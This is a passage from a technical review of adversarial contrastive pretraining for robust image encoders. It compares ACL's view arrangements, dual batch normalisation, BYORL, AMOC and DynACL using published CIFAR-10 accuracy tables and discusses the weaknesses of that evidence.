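RoCL puts two clean views and one attacked view of each image into the same loss, and the attacked view can pull the clean ones towards other images. In the same year, Jiang and colleagues tested three ways to arrange the views. They attacked one view of each pair, attacked both, or kept one pair clean and trained an attacked pair beside it. Their final method, Adversarial Contrastive Learning (ACL), uses the third arrangement.

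### Three arrangements of the attack

All three variants start from SimCLR's two random views of an image, here $v$ and $v'$.

Adversarial-to-adversarial (A2A) attacks both views and trains the encoder to match the results. PGD searches for the two perturbations together. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards Robust Foundation Models* writes out the updates, with $\ell$ for the contrastive loss:

$$v^{k+1} = \Pi_{B(v^0,\epsilon)}\big(v^{k}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_{v^k}\,\ell(v^k,v'^k))\big)$$

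$$v'^{k+1} = \Pi_{B(v'^0,\epsilon)}\big(v'^{k}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_{v'^k}\,\ell(v^k,v'^k))\big)$$

RoCL's attack moves one view away from a fixed clean partner. Here the partner moves away as well.

Adversarial-to-standard (A2S) attacks only $v$ and matches it with the clean $v'$. Jiang and colleagues wanted to avoid making the encoder withstand two attacks at once.

Dual stream (DS) is the version that later papers usually mean by "ACL". One training step goes as follows.

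1. Take a batch of 512 images and draw two random alterations of each, which gives the clean views $v$ and $v'$.
2. Run five PGD steps on both views together, as in A2A, to get $v+\delta$ and $v'+\delta'$.
3. Compute the contrastive loss on the clean pair, using the network's normalisation settings for clean inputs.
4. Compute the contrastive loss on the attacked pair, using a separate group of normalisation settings.
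5. Add the two losses, then update the shared weights and both groups of settings.

The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DS}} = \ell(v,\,v';\,\theta,\theta_{bn}) + w\,\ell(v+\delta,\,v'+\delta';\,\theta,\theta_{bn}^{adv})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the shared weights and $\theta_{bn}$ and $\theta_{bn}^{adv}$ for the two groups of normalisation settings. Jiang and colleagues set $w=1$. DynACL, which Luo, Wang and Wang (2023), in *Rethinking the Effect of Data Augmentation in Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, built on ACL, changes the balance during training.

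Each of the two terms takes its positives and negatives from its own branch, so the loss never compares a clean view with an attacked one. RoCL and TRADES both penalise the distance between an image and its attacked copy, but in DS any agreement between the two has to come from the shared weights. Jiang and colleagues likened the loss to classical adversarial training, which they described as a balance between standard and worst-case terms. But the objective of Mądry and colleagues has only the worst-case term, so DS is closer to the older practice of training on a mixture of clean and attacked images. That practice had a known problem with normalisation, which ACL inherited.

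### Accuracy after adversarial finetuning

For each variant, Jiang and colleagues pretrained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 1,000 epochs, added a linear layer and ran adversarial full finetuning (AFF). They finetuned with the TRADES loss at $1/\lambda=6$, normally for 25 epochs, and kept the checkpoint with the best robust accuracy on held-out images.

| Pretraining | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy |
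|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 79.90% | 49.36% |
| SimCLR, no attack | 81.57% | 49.97% |
| A2A, both views attacked | 78.68% | 50.12% |
| A2S, one view attacked | 80.82% | 52.11% |
| DS, clean pair and attacked pair | 82.19% | 52.82% |

DS beats SimCLR by 2.85 points under PGD, so attacks during pretraining can improve robustness even after AFF. The earlier experiments with Rotation, Jigsaw and Selfie showed almost no such benefit. DS leads A2S by only 0.71 points, which is too small a difference to trust without AutoAttack. Its 1.37-point lead in clean accuracy is a somewhat better reason to prefer DS.

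A2A gains only 0.15 points of PGD accuracy over SimCLR and loses 2.89 points of clean accuracy, which leaves it below a network with no pretraining. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the severity of the task, since A2A trains only for worst-case agreement. SimCLR's crops and colour changes already make the views hard to match. If one perturbation can move a view's output by a certain distance, two can open a gap of up to twice that distance. The encoder then has to ignore any feature that either perturbation can alter, and some of those features help to distinguish classes. A2A also never trains on an unperturbed view, so nothing in its loss directly rewards representing clean images well.

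Identity confusion, which Yu and colleagues found in RoCL, probably makes this worse. The attack can move each of the two views near a different wrong image, and the loss then pulls the views together. DS includes the same attacked pair, but its clean term also trains the shared weights on unattacked pairs.

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?*, compared similar arrangements inside their own method, AdvCL, but froze the encoder after pretraining. With a linear classifier trained on clean images (SLF), attacking one view gave 77.07% clean accuracy and 42.12% under PGD. Attacking both gave 73.12% and 42.48%, so the second attack again lowered clean accuracy and added almost no robustness. Adding the clean pair raised the scores to 74.22% and 43.51%, recovering only about a quarter of the lost clean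 accuracy, whereas DS had the best clean accuracy in the AFF results. The two tests aren't quite the same, because AdvCL's loss also compares clean views with attacked ones, but the case for DS over attacking a single view looks weaker when the encoder is frozen.

DS also improved results after AFF on CIFAR-100, where it raised PGD accuracy from 23.07% to 28.33% and clean accuracy from 49.12% to 56.77%. The gain on CIFAR-10 was smaller with a larger network, Wide-ResNet-34-10, where PGD accuracy rose from 55.46% to 56.72%. DS also beat Selfie pretraining by an average of 2.42 points on 19 kinds of image damage, and it helped when only 1% or 10% of the training images had labels. The 19 kinds are things like fog, blur and JPEG compression, which don't involve an attacker, though Jiang and colleagues call them "unforeseen attacks".

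### One set of normalisation layers or two

Batch normalisation keeps the numbers inside a network on a stable scale. A convolutional layer produces many channels, each the output of one filter, and the normalisation layer after it rescales every channel separately:

$$\hat{a} = \gamma\,\frac{a-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta$$

Here $a$ is the channel's value at some point in the image, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the channel's mean and standard deviation over the current batch. The network learns the scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$. During training the layer also keeps running averages of the statistics, which it uses at test time so that the result for one image doesn't depend on the others in its batch.

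The formula uses one mean and one standard deviation for the whole batch. These may poorly describe a batch that mixes clean and attacked images, because a perturbation that is tiny in the pixels can grow as it passes through the layers. In *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, Xie and Yuille (2019) plotted the running statistics of a network that normalised clean and attacked ImageNet images separately. The attacked images had larger means and variances. They concluded that clean and attacked images come from two different domains, and that statistics computed on the mixture suit neither.

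To illustrate the problem with made-up numbers, suppose a channel has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5 on clean images, and mean 1.5 and standard deviation 1 on attacked ones. A value of 1.5 is then one standard deviation above average for a clean image and exactly average for an attacked one. In an equal mixture, the mean is 1.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.83, so the layer turns 1.5 into about 0.30 for both kinds of image, and that difference is lost before the next layer.

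Dual batch normalisation gives every normalisation layer two sets of statistics and parameters, one for clean batches and one for attacked batches. All the convolutional weights are shared. A ResNet-18 has 4,800 normalised channels, so each set holds 9,600 learned parameters, compared with about 11 million shared weights, and the extra storage is trivial.

*Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (2019) introduced separate normalisation for attacked and clean images to raise clean accuracy. Xie and Yuille used it for robustness. Their ResNet-152 kept 39.2% accuracy against a 2,000-step PGD attack when they trained it on attacked images alone, but only 20.9% when they added clean images. With separate normalisation, the mixed training reached 38.3%.

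ACL gained somewhat less from the separation, but still a lot. Jiang and colleagues pretrained A2S and DS with one shared set and with two separate sets, then ran AFF.

| Variant | Normalisation | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2S | One shared set | 75.15% | 35.60% |
| A2S | Two sets, clean set kept | 81.54% | 51.59% |
| A2S | Two sets, attacked set kept | 80.82% | 52.11% |
| DS | One shared set | 73.15% | 40.10% |
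| DS | Two sets, clean set kept | 82.46% | 52.36% |
| DS | Two sets, attacked set kept | 82.19% | 52.82% |

Sharing one set lowers DS's PGD accuracy by 12.72 points, leaving it nine points below random initialisation. Poor statistics seem unlikely to be the whole explanation, because finetuning updates every weight and re-estimates the statistics, so the network should recover if they were the only problem. SimCLR weights start with almost no robustness and still reach 49.97%. The shared set must have harmed the convolutional weights themselves, or made them a bad starting point in some other way.

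### Statistics or learned parameters

A second set of normalization layers gives the attacked and clean branches their own statistics and their own learned scale and shift. Later experiments on supervised networks tested these separately and found that the scale and shift matter more than the statistics.

Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2022), in *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training*, trained a ResNet-50 on clean ImageNet images and images attacked with a budget of 4/255. When both kinds of image shared the same normalisation statistics, scales and shifts, robust accuracy fell almost to zero by the end of training. When they shared only the statistics, robust accuracy was more than 34%, matching full dual normalisation. The paper also tested layer normalisation and group normalisation, which compute their statistics on each image alone and so can't mix clean images with attacked ones.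 Robustness still collapsed unless clean and attacked images had separate scales and shifts. Xie and Yuille had reported that group normalisation was enough without separate scales and shifts. Rebuffi and colleagues attributed that result to a weaker attack in the earlier tests.

In *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran the same kind of test on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and a budget of 8/255. In the networks with separate parts, they tested the part trained on attacked images.

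| Separate for clean and attacked inputs | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy, 10 steps | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 88.06% | 49.75% | 7.03% |
| Statistics only | 85.49% | 49.39% | 42.96% |
| Scale and shift only | 81.86% | 50.99% | 44.63% |
| Both | 82.77% | 51.33% | 46.19% |

At this budget, separating either the statistics or the scales and shifts restores most of the robustness. At 16/255, separate statistics alone gave only 10.64% under AutoAttack, while separate scales and shifts gave 23.43%, about the same as separating both. The fully shared network looks nearly as robust as the others under PGD, and only AutoAttack reveals that it is less robust. ACL's 40.10% for the shared set was measured with PGD, so it may well overstate the robustness.

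Zhang and colleagues also found a flaw in the evidence that clean and attacked images form two domains. In a network with dual normalisation, the two kinds of image pass through different scales and shifts, which change the statistics of every later layer. When both kinds passed through the same scales and shifts, their statistics were almost the same. Zhang and colleagues also compared attacked images with images carrying random noise of the same size, using a network trained on clean images. The attack and the noise moved the statistics about equally far from those of clean images, although accuracy was 86.6% with noise and zero under attack.

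Their own explanation is that clean accuracy and robustness are two tasks, and that a shared network needs a few separate parameters for each. This fits ACL's results better than the two-domain account, because a conflict between tasks could damage the shared weights in a way that finetuning doesn't quickly undo. But both groups trained with labels, so applying the conclusion to contrastive pretraining is an extrapolation.

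### The linear test and what to deploy

After pretraining, an ACL encoder can run with either set of normalisation layers. Jiang and colleagues froze a DS encoder in each setting and trained a new linear classifier on its features, using clean images (SLF) or attacked ones (ALF).

| Normalisation set | Linear classifier trained on | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean images | 91.02% | 0.20% |
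| Clean | Attacked images | 82.63% | 0.28% |
| Attacked | Clean images | 79.76% | 30.31% |
| Attacked | Attacked images | 74.22% | 44.22% |

All four rows use the same convolutional weights. Accuracy under PGD is 44.22% with the attacked set and 0.28% with the clean set, even though the classifier was trained on attacked images both times. With the clean set, the encoder behaves much like the plain SimCLR encoder that Kim and colleagues tested. Zhang and colleagues' supervised network had a similar gap, with 51.33% in one setting and 0.32% in the other.

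Robustness in ACL therefore depends on both the weights and the set of normalisation layers used with them. Anyone who deploys the encoder has to load the attacked set. An ordinary accuracy check would lead them to choose the clean set instead, because it scores eleven points higher on unmodified images, but it provides no defence against attacks.

A user also cannot get both high scores by switching between the two sets of parameters for each image. *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* (2022) points out that nothing tells the system whether an incoming image is clean or attacked. Jiang and colleagues use the attacked set for every input and accept the lower clean accuracy. *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2024) makes the same choice in supervised training and discards the clean set afterwards. Rebuffi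 and colleagues average the two sets with an adjustable weight, so that a user can choose a point between the clean and the robust behaviour. They demonstrated this with a supervised vision transformer, and the chosen weight is still the same for all images.

When Zhang and colleagues kept the attacked scales and shifts but inserted the clean set's stored statistics, PGD accuracy fell from 51.33% to 17.1%. When they instead recomputed the statistics by running clean images through the network with the attacked parameters, accuracy was 51.75%. So a user with only clean images can probably re-estimate the statistics safely, as long as they keep the attacked set's scales and shifts.

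This difference nearly disappears under AFF. DS still reaches 52.36% after full finetuning from the clean set, which has essentially no robustness under a linear classifier. That is less than half a point below the attacked set. SimCLR also starts with almost no robustness but reaches only 49.97%. Pretraining on attacked images evidently leaves something useful in the shared weights that the linear test doesn't detect.

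The 30.31% under SLF is less certain than the other results. Fan and colleagues measured 42.87% for ACL under the same protocol, more than twelve points higher, while the two groups' ALF results differ by only about one point (44.22% and 45.40%). The SLF gap may come from how each group trained the clean linear classifier. RoCL's original SLF score was 40.27%, about ten points above the lower ACL figure and more than two points below the higher one.

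### Speed of finetuning

ACL also shortens adversarial finetuning. Starting from DS weights, the network reached 47.38% robust accuracy on held-out images after one epoch. A network starting from random weights needed 74 more epochs to reach the same accuracy. Longer finetuning could hurt. When Jiang and colleagues postponed the learning rate drop, the DS network overfitted and finished 1.0 point lower.

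The 74 epochs probably exaggerate the difference. Robust accuracy tends to jump when the learning rate drops, and in Jiang and colleagues' plot the randomly initialised network seems to catch up at about that moment, so an earlier drop might have closed the gap sooner. The plot also has no curve for SimCLR weights, so readers can't separate the effect of the attacks from that of pretraining in general. Clean pretraining had already given most of the speed-up in Chen and colleagues' Rotation, Jigsaw and Selfie experiments. ACL pretraining also takes 1,000 epochs, with a five-step attack on two views of every image, so it saves time overall mainly for someone who finetunes the same encoder many times or downloads one that somebody else has trained.

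## Momentum encoders and training without negatives in BYORL and AMOC

RoCL and ACL take their negatives from the current batch, so a bigger batch makes the matching task harder by giving the network more wrong images to rule out. In *Adversarial Momentum-Contrastive Pre-Training* (Xu, Li and Yang, 2020), an ACL encoder trained for 200 epochs with 512 images per batch had 33.19% accuracy under PGD, using a linear classifier trained on clean images (SLF). With 64 images per batch, accuracy was 26.24%.

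Attacking large batches takes a lot of memory in contrastive learning because the loss compares every view with the rest of the batch, so training needs all of those outputs together. In supervised adversarial training, each image has its own loss, so a small graphics card can process a large batch a few images at a time. Even without attacks, He, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning*, could fit at most 1,024 ImageNet images per batch on a machine with eight 32-gigabyte graphics cards. Averaging the gradients of several small batches doesn't help, because each image is still compared only with the negatives in its own small batch. When Grill, Strub and colleagues (2020) tried this with SimCLR in *Bootstrap Your Own Latent*, its accuracy fell quickly as the batches shrank.

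BYORL avoids the problem by training without negatives, while AMOC does so by storing negatives from earlier batches. Both need a second copy of the network, whose weights are a slow moving average of the first one's.

### BYOL

BYORL builds on BYOL, the method that Grill and colleagues introduced. BYOL trains an online network to predict the output of a target network. The online network has an encoder, a projector and a second small network called the predictor. The target network has only an encoder and a projector, with weights of its own. For two views $v$ and $v'$ of an image, let $p$ be the online network's prediction from $v$ and $z'$ the target's output for $v'$. The loss is

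$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BYOL}} = 2 - 2\,\mathrm{sim}(p, z')$$

BYOL also computes this loss with the two views swapped, and adds the two. The gradient of the sum updates only the online weights $\theta$. The target weights $\xi$ then move a little way towards them:

$$\xi \leftarrow m\,\xi + (1-m)\,\theta$$

The momentum $m$ starts at 0.996 and rises to 1 during training. At 0.996, the target is roughly an average of the online network over its last 250 updates. After pretraining, users keep only the online encoder.

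BYOL's loss doesn't use views of other images, so batch size matters much less. Its ImageNet accuracy stayed stable for batches of 256 to 4,096 images. But the loss doesn't prevent collapse, since a network that gives every image the same output would have a loss of zero.

Grill and colleagues didn't see BYOL collapse, and they offered a partly hypothetical explanation. The target's weights follow a moving average of the online network's weights instead of the gradient of the loss, so training doesn't push the two networks jointly towards the constant solution. If the predictor is always close to the best possible one, the remaining loss measures how much of the target's output the online features fail to explain, and discarding information from those features can't reduce it.

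Experiments with BYOL support the claim that both the predictor and the target network matter. A linear classifier on BYOL features scored 72.5% on ImageNet after 300 epochs, but 0.2% without the predictor and 0.3% without the target network. Raising the predictor's learning rate brought accuracy without a target network up to 66.5%. The target network may therefore help mainly by changing slowly enough for the predictor to keep up.

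Ordinary BYOL features are no more robust than SimCLR's. Gowal and colleagues measured 94.76% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and 0.00% under attack. When they used the features to search for similar images, a photograph of an aeroplane returned other aeroplanes, but a nearly identical attacked copy returned animals. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) reports that BYOL's accuracy on ImageNet is below 1% under two of the paper's PGD settings and 0.02% under the Carlini–Wagner attack.

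### BYORL's attack

Bootstrap Your Own Robust Latents (BYORL), which Gowal and colleagues published in 2021, adds a PGD attack to the online side of BYOL.

1. Draw two random views $v$ and $v'$ of each of 512 images.
2. Pass $v'$ through the target network, without any attack, to get $z'$.
3. Run 40 attack steps on $v$ through the online network, to make its prediction as dissimilar to $z'$ as possible.
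4. Compute BYOL's loss between the prediction for the attacked view and $z'$.
5. Swap the views, attack $v'$ in the same way against the target's output for $v$, and add the second loss.
6. Update the online weights with the gradient and the target weights by averaging.

If $\kappa$ stands for the online encoder, projector and predictor together, the attack looks for

$$\delta^{\star} = \arg\min_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\ \mathrm{sim}\big(\kappa(v+\delta;\theta),\,z'\big)$$

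and PGD approximates it by repeating

$$\delta^{k+1} = \Pi_{\mathcal{S}}\Big(\delta^{k} - \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_{\delta^{k}}\,\mathrm{sim}(\kappa(v+\delta^{k};\theta),\,z')\big)\Big)$$

The update rule printed in the BYORL paper has a plus sign instead of this minus sign, which would bring the view closer to its target. That must be a misprint, because the paper defines the attack as minimising the similarity. The survey *Adversarial Pretraining of Self-Supervised Deep Networks* (2022) describes the same attack as raising BYOL's loss, which is equivalent.

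The online network trains only on attacked views. Like the objective of Mądry and colleagues, the loss has no separate term for clean images. They enter it only through the target. Because the online network receives only one kind of input, it doesn't need ACL's dual batch normalisation.

### Two designs that Gowal and colleagues rejected

The attack could also run through the target network, leaving the online network with clean images. Gowal and colleagues found this less stable. They blamed batch normalisation, because an online network that processes only clean images computes statistics that don't fit the attacked images going through the target. The design probably has a second disadvantage, since only the online weights follow the gradient and the online network never processes an attacked image. Xu and colleagues later tried similar arrangements in AMOC and got no robustness from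 them with a clean linear classifier.

The other rejected design passes both the clean and the attacked view through the online network and trains the two predictions to agree with each other as well as with the target. Like the second term of TRADES, the extra agreement term rewards collapse. RoCL can match clean and attacked views directly because its negatives penalise a constant output. BYOL has no such penalty, and Gowal and colleagues found that the extra term increased the risk of collapse.

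They gave no accuracies for either design, so it's hard to tell how serious the problems were. TARO, the method that gives each attack a target image, does match attacked views with clean ones in a network trained without negatives. It blocks the gradient on one side of each comparison and doesn't collapse.

### BYORL on CIFAR-10

Gowal and colleagues used a ResNet-34 with double the usual width for most experiments that used only CIFAR-10. In other runs they added 500,000 unlabelled images from 80 Million Tiny Images and quadrupled the width. They froze each encoder and trained a linear classifier on it. Their test attack combines three of AutoAttack's four attacks with another strong one, so the scores are closer to AutoAttack accuracy than to ordinary PGD accuracy.

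They tested two kinds of perturbation. One is the usual change of up to 8/255 per pixel value. The other is an $\ell_2$ perturbation with a total length of at most 128/255, or about 0.5 on a 0-to-1 pixel scale. This is an easier threat, because changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR image by 8/255 gives a perturbation about 1.74 long. With the extra images and all 50,000 labels, the results were:

| Attack limit | Linear classifier trained on | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
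|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_2$, 128/255 | Attacked images | 93.01% | 77.61% |
| $\ell_2$, 128/255 | Clean images | 93.19% | 77.09% |
| 8/255 per pixel | Attacked images | 84.96% | 52.75% |
| 8/255 per pixel | Clean images | 86.57% | 50.94% |

Training BYORL's classifier on attacked images adds less than two points of robustness, compared with seven for RoCL and fourteen for ACL in their original papers. BYORL's robustness therefore seems to come almost entirely from pretraining.

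The best earlier result at the $\ell_2$ limit was 72.91%, from a network trained with all the labels. BYORL reached 75.50% even with 1% of the labels, or 500 images. The extra unlabelled images account for much of this result. Without them, BYORL with 500 labels scored 65.43%, below the 69.24% that a supervised network had reached. The extra images also mattered at 8/255 per pixel, where BYORL's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 alone was only about 43%, whether the network was double or quadruple width (43.24% and 43.19%).

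The BYORL paper also compares the method with pseudo-labelling. This baseline trains an ordinary classifier on the labelled images, uses it to label the rest, and then runs supervised adversarial training on everything. When all the images are labelled, the baseline is the same as supervised adversarial training, and BYORL trails it by a few points for perturbations of 8/255 per pixel. With few labels, BYORL is up to twice as accurate. Across the experiments, BYORL with 500 labels matched or beat the baseline with 5,000 to 10,000.

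A classifier trained on 500 images makes many mistakes, and adversarial training on its pseudo-labels reproduces them. BYORL uses labels only to fit the linear classifier, and its accuracy stops improving at about 2,500 labels. But Gowal and colleagues could have used a stronger pseudo-labelling baseline. They trained the labelling network from scratch on the few labelled images, and clean BYOL features would probably have given it much better pseudo-labels. The experiment shows that BYORL beats naive pseudo-labelling, but not whether robustness has to be learned during the label-free stage.

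### Transfer from CIFAR-10

Gowal and colleagues also took encoders pretrained on CIFAR-10 and trained linear classifiers for two other datasets, using attacked images. They compared BYORL's features with those from the last layer before the classifier in the pseudo-labelling network. These are the robust accuracies with all labels of the new dataset:

| New dataset | Attack limit | BYORL features | Pseudo-labelling features |
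|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 | $\ell_2$, 128/255 | 57.88% | 53.23% |
| CIFAR-100 | $\ell_2$, 128/255 | 28.24% | 14.43% |
| STL-10 | 8/255 per pixel | 37.28% | 37.79% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 per pixel | 14.82% | 7.21% |

BYORL's advantage over pseudo-labelling is large on CIFAR-100 and small or absent on STL-10. With 1% of the STL-10 labels, the pseudo-labelling features did better at the $\ell_2$ limit, by 37.71% to 33.85%. Most STL-10 classes also occur in CIFAR-10, so features trained to separate the CIFAR-10 classes already suit STL-10. CIFAR-100 needs distinctions that CIFAR-10 labels don't provide, and there BYORL doubles the robust accuracy. Both encoders still did much worse than networks trained directly on CIFAR-100.

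### Weak attacks without negatives

BYORL depends heavily on the strength of its training attack. Gowal and colleagues varied the number of steps at 8/255 per pixel.

| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 5 steps | 85.26% | 1.05% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 81.44% | 37.88% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 80.29% | 42.58% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 79.60% | 43.41% |
| PGD with adaptive step size, 40 steps | 80.47% | 43.64% |

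ACL trains on five-step attacks and RoCL on seven-step ones, and both get useful robustness, but BYORL gets almost none with five steps. Gowal and colleagues attribute this to gradient masking, in which training makes a network's gradients uninformative to weak attacks but leaves the network vulnerable to strong ones. They conclude that robust training without labels needs stronger attacks than supervised adversarial training does, though this may be true only of methods without negatives, such as BYORL.

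In their work on TARO, Kim and colleagues blame the lack of negatives, which leaves the attack with no other image to move towards. In a plot of the features, views attacked this way stayed close to the clean ones and far from the borders between classes. Training on them teaches the encoder little about the confusions that a later attack on a classifier will exploit. TARO's targets had helped RoCL only a little, but they helped BYOL and SimSiam much more. SimSiam is a simpler relative of BYOL that uses the current network as its own target and blocks the gradient on that side. Kim and colleagues used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with ten attack steps and SLF.

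| Method | Training attack | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BYOL | Untargeted | 72.65% | 16.20% | 0.01% |
| BYOL | Targeted | 84.52% | 31.20% | 22.01% |
| SimSiam | Untargeted | 71.78% | 32.28% | 24.41% |
| SimSiam | Targeted | 74.87% | 44.71% | 36.39% |

Most of the gain comes from having a target, even a random one. SimSiam reached 42.85% under PGD with randomly chosen targets, less than two points below the full method. A random target is much like a single negative, so this result supports the diagnosis better than it supports TARO's way of choosing targets. Kim and colleagues also prove that attacks without negatives produce smaller perturbations, but only for a linear model and with rough approximations.

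Gowal and colleagues released no official code for BYORL, so the untargeted BYOL row is Kim and colleagues' own version. They explain its low score by the smaller network and the ten-step attack. Neither seems sufficient, because in the original experiments training with ten-step PGD still gave 37.88% accuracy under a stronger test attack, and halving the network's width lowered accuracy by about two points. Accuracy drops so steeply between ten and five steps that a small difference in the setup could change the result a lot. The row is therefore a poor estimate of what BYORL can do, though it shows how fragile the method is. Gowal and colleagues solved the problem by using more attack steps. Kim and colleagues used targets instead, which is much faster because choosing them adds less than 5% to training time.

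Ghofrani and Jamshidi (2025) also train without negatives in *An Empirical Study of Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff and Training Efficiency in Self-Supervised Learning*. They attack 16 crops of each image and train the crops' outputs to agree with their average. A second loss term prevents collapse by rewarding outputs that vary in many independent directions, which a constant output can't do. After 30 epochs, their encoder had 28.49% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD, compared with 16.81% for their adversarially trained SimCLR after 500 epochs. Both are far below the 40.27% that Kim, Tack and Hwang reported for RoCL, so the result is better evidence for quick training than for high robustness.

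### Stored negatives in MoCo

Unlike BYORL, AMOC uses many negatives. It extends Momentum Contrast (MoCo), which He and colleagues designed to separate the number of negatives from the batch size. MoCo has a query encoder, which is trained by gradient descent, and a key encoder, whose weights are updated from the query encoder's by the same averaging rule as BYOL's target network. One view of an image goes through the query encoder, and the other goes through the key encoder to give the positive. The loss has the same form as SimCLR's, but the negatives are the key encoder's outputs from recent batches, which MoCo keeps in a queue.

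After each update, the newest of these outputs, called keys, replace the oldest in the queue. The queue stores only short vectors, so 32,768 keys of 128 numbers each take about 17 megabytes. The loss sends no gradient back through them.

The keys in the queue come from slightly different versions of the key encoder, so the method works only if that encoder changes slowly. When He and colleagues copied the query encoder's weights into the key encoder at every step, they got poor results, and a momentum of 0.999 worked much better than 0.9. An older approach stored one vector for every image in the dataset and refreshed it only when that image came up again. These vectors were staler, and accuracy on ImageNet was 2.6 points lower than MoCo's. Xu and colleagues call AMOC's queues memory banks, but He and colleagues use that name only for the older approach.

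Adding negatives may help less than the size of these queues suggests. *Dual Temperature Helps Contrastive Learning Without Many Negative Samples* (2022) splits MoCo's gradient into a direction and a scalar weight and varies the number of negatives separately for each. On CIFAR-100, 64 negatives were enough for the direction, but the weight needed many more.

### AMOC

Adversarial Momentum-Contrastive learning (AMOC) adds an attacked query and a second memory bank to MoCo. Its query encoder also has dual batch normalisation, as in ACL. Each update has five steps.

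1. Draw two views of every image and run a five-step PGD attack on the first.
2. Pass the first view through the query encoder twice, once clean and once attacked, using the matching normalisation layers. Pass the second view, clean, through the key encoder.
3. Compute one contrastive loss for the clean query, with negatives from a bank of clean keys, and another for the attacked query, with negatives from a bank of attacked keys. Both use the clean second view as the positive.
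4. Update the query encoder with the equally weighted average of the two losses, and the key encoder by averaging.
5. Add the clean keys to the clean bank. Pass the attacked views through the key encoder and add the results to the attacked bank.

The attacked view therefore has to match a clean one, as in RoCL, whereas ACL matches two attacked views. Xu and colleagues argue that adversarial examples change as the network changes, so a contrastive method needs large batches and long training to learn what they have in common. A bank of recent attacked keys should make the task more consistent between batches.

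They compared AMOC with ACL on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-18 and linear classifiers trained on clean images (SLF) or attacked ones (ALF).

| Method | Batch size | Epochs | Clean, SLF | PGD, SLF | Clean, ALF | PGD, ALF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACL | 64 | 200 | 70.53% | 26.24% | 62.83% | 35.76% |
| ACL | 256 | 200 | 77.14% | 32.72% | 68.60% | 40.36% |
| ACL | 512 | 200 | 77.17% | 33.19% | 69.13% | 40.42% |
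| ACL | 512 | 1,000 | 82.08% | 40.67% | 74.18% | 44.99% |
| AMOC | 64 | 200 | 77.74% | 37.56% | 73.29% | 43.39% |
| AMOC | 256 | 200 | 79.10% | 37.12% | 74.36% | 43.36% |
| AMOC | 256 | 1,000 | 86.12% | 45.29% | 81.91% | 50.28% |

After 200 epochs of pretraining, AMOC with 64 images per batch beats ACL with 512 on all four measures. AMOC's results barely change between batch sizes of 64 and 256, so it removes the need for large batches. Xu and colleagues repeated the 200-epoch pretraining five times and found the differences between the methods statistically significant.

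Small batches save memory but not time. AMOC took 276 seconds per epoch with 64 images per batch and 240 seconds with 256, so any time saved has to come from running fewer epochs. Xu and colleagues describe 200 epochs of AMOC, which took 13 hours, as comparable under ALF to 1,000 epochs of ACL, which took 67 hours. AMOC is 1.6 points behind ACL under ALF and 3.6 points behind under SLF.

The memory banks don't seem to explain most of AMOC's lead. When Xu and colleagues used the clean bank for both losses, PGD accuracy fell by only 0.25 points under SLF and 0.47 under ALF, which only weakly supports their claim that the attacked bank is essential. Changing the length of the banks also had little effect, so having many negatives can't be the main reason. The averaged key encoder may help by itself, since Grill and colleagues raised SimCLR's ImageNet accuracy from 69.4% to 70.7% by adding one.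 AMOC and ACL also differ in several training settings, which Zhang and colleagues consider the likelier cause in their 2022 DeACL paper.

### Attacking the keys

Xu and colleagues also tried attacking the key in the second loss. When the key was attacked and the query was clean, the encoder reached 78% to 79% accuracy on clean images under SLF and 0.00% under PGD. In these versions, the query encoder, which is the only one the gradient reaches, never receives an attacked image.

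Attacking both the query and the key gave 34.44% accuracy under PGD when the negatives came from the attacked bank. When they came from the clean bank, the classifier scored 10.00% on every measure, the same as guessing among ten classes. Xu and colleagues say that attacked keys make vague positives, but this doesn't explain why the choice of bank matters so much. A more likely cause is that when the positive is attacked and all the negatives are clean, the network can find the match just by detecting the attack, and it can then give every attacked image the same output. Negatives therefore prevent collapse only if they have been altered in the same way as the positive.

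### AMOC under AutoAttack and after finetuning

Testing with PGD overestimates the robustness of AMOC's frozen encoder. After 200 epochs, with a classifier trained on attacked images, its accuracy was 43.46% under PGD but 34.61% under AutoAttack. Supervised adversarial training lost only about four points in the same tests, from 45.50% to 41.57%.

Adversarial full finetuning (AFF) closes this gap. TRADES training from AMOC's weights reached 82.76% accuracy on clean images and 48.75% under AutoAttack, compared with 81.11% and 47.07% from random weights. On CIFAR-100, AMOC raised AutoAttack accuracy from 21.70% to 24.08%. These gains are modest, but more convincing than a lead measured only with PGD.

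## Changing augmentation and loss weights during training in DynACL

ACL keeps its random crops and colour changes equally strong throughout training. Luo and colleagues found that this strong augmentation helps an encoder learn useful features but limits its robustness. Their method, Dynamic Adversarial Contrastive Learning (DynACL), starts with augmentation at full strength and weakens it in steps, while moving weight from ACL's clean loss to its attacked loss. On CIFAR-10, DynACL raised AutoAttack accuracy from ACL's 37.62% to 45.04%, using a frozen ResNet-18 with a linear classifier trained on clean images (SLF). The accuracies below come from the same test unless stated otherwise.

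### Why no fixed strength is enough

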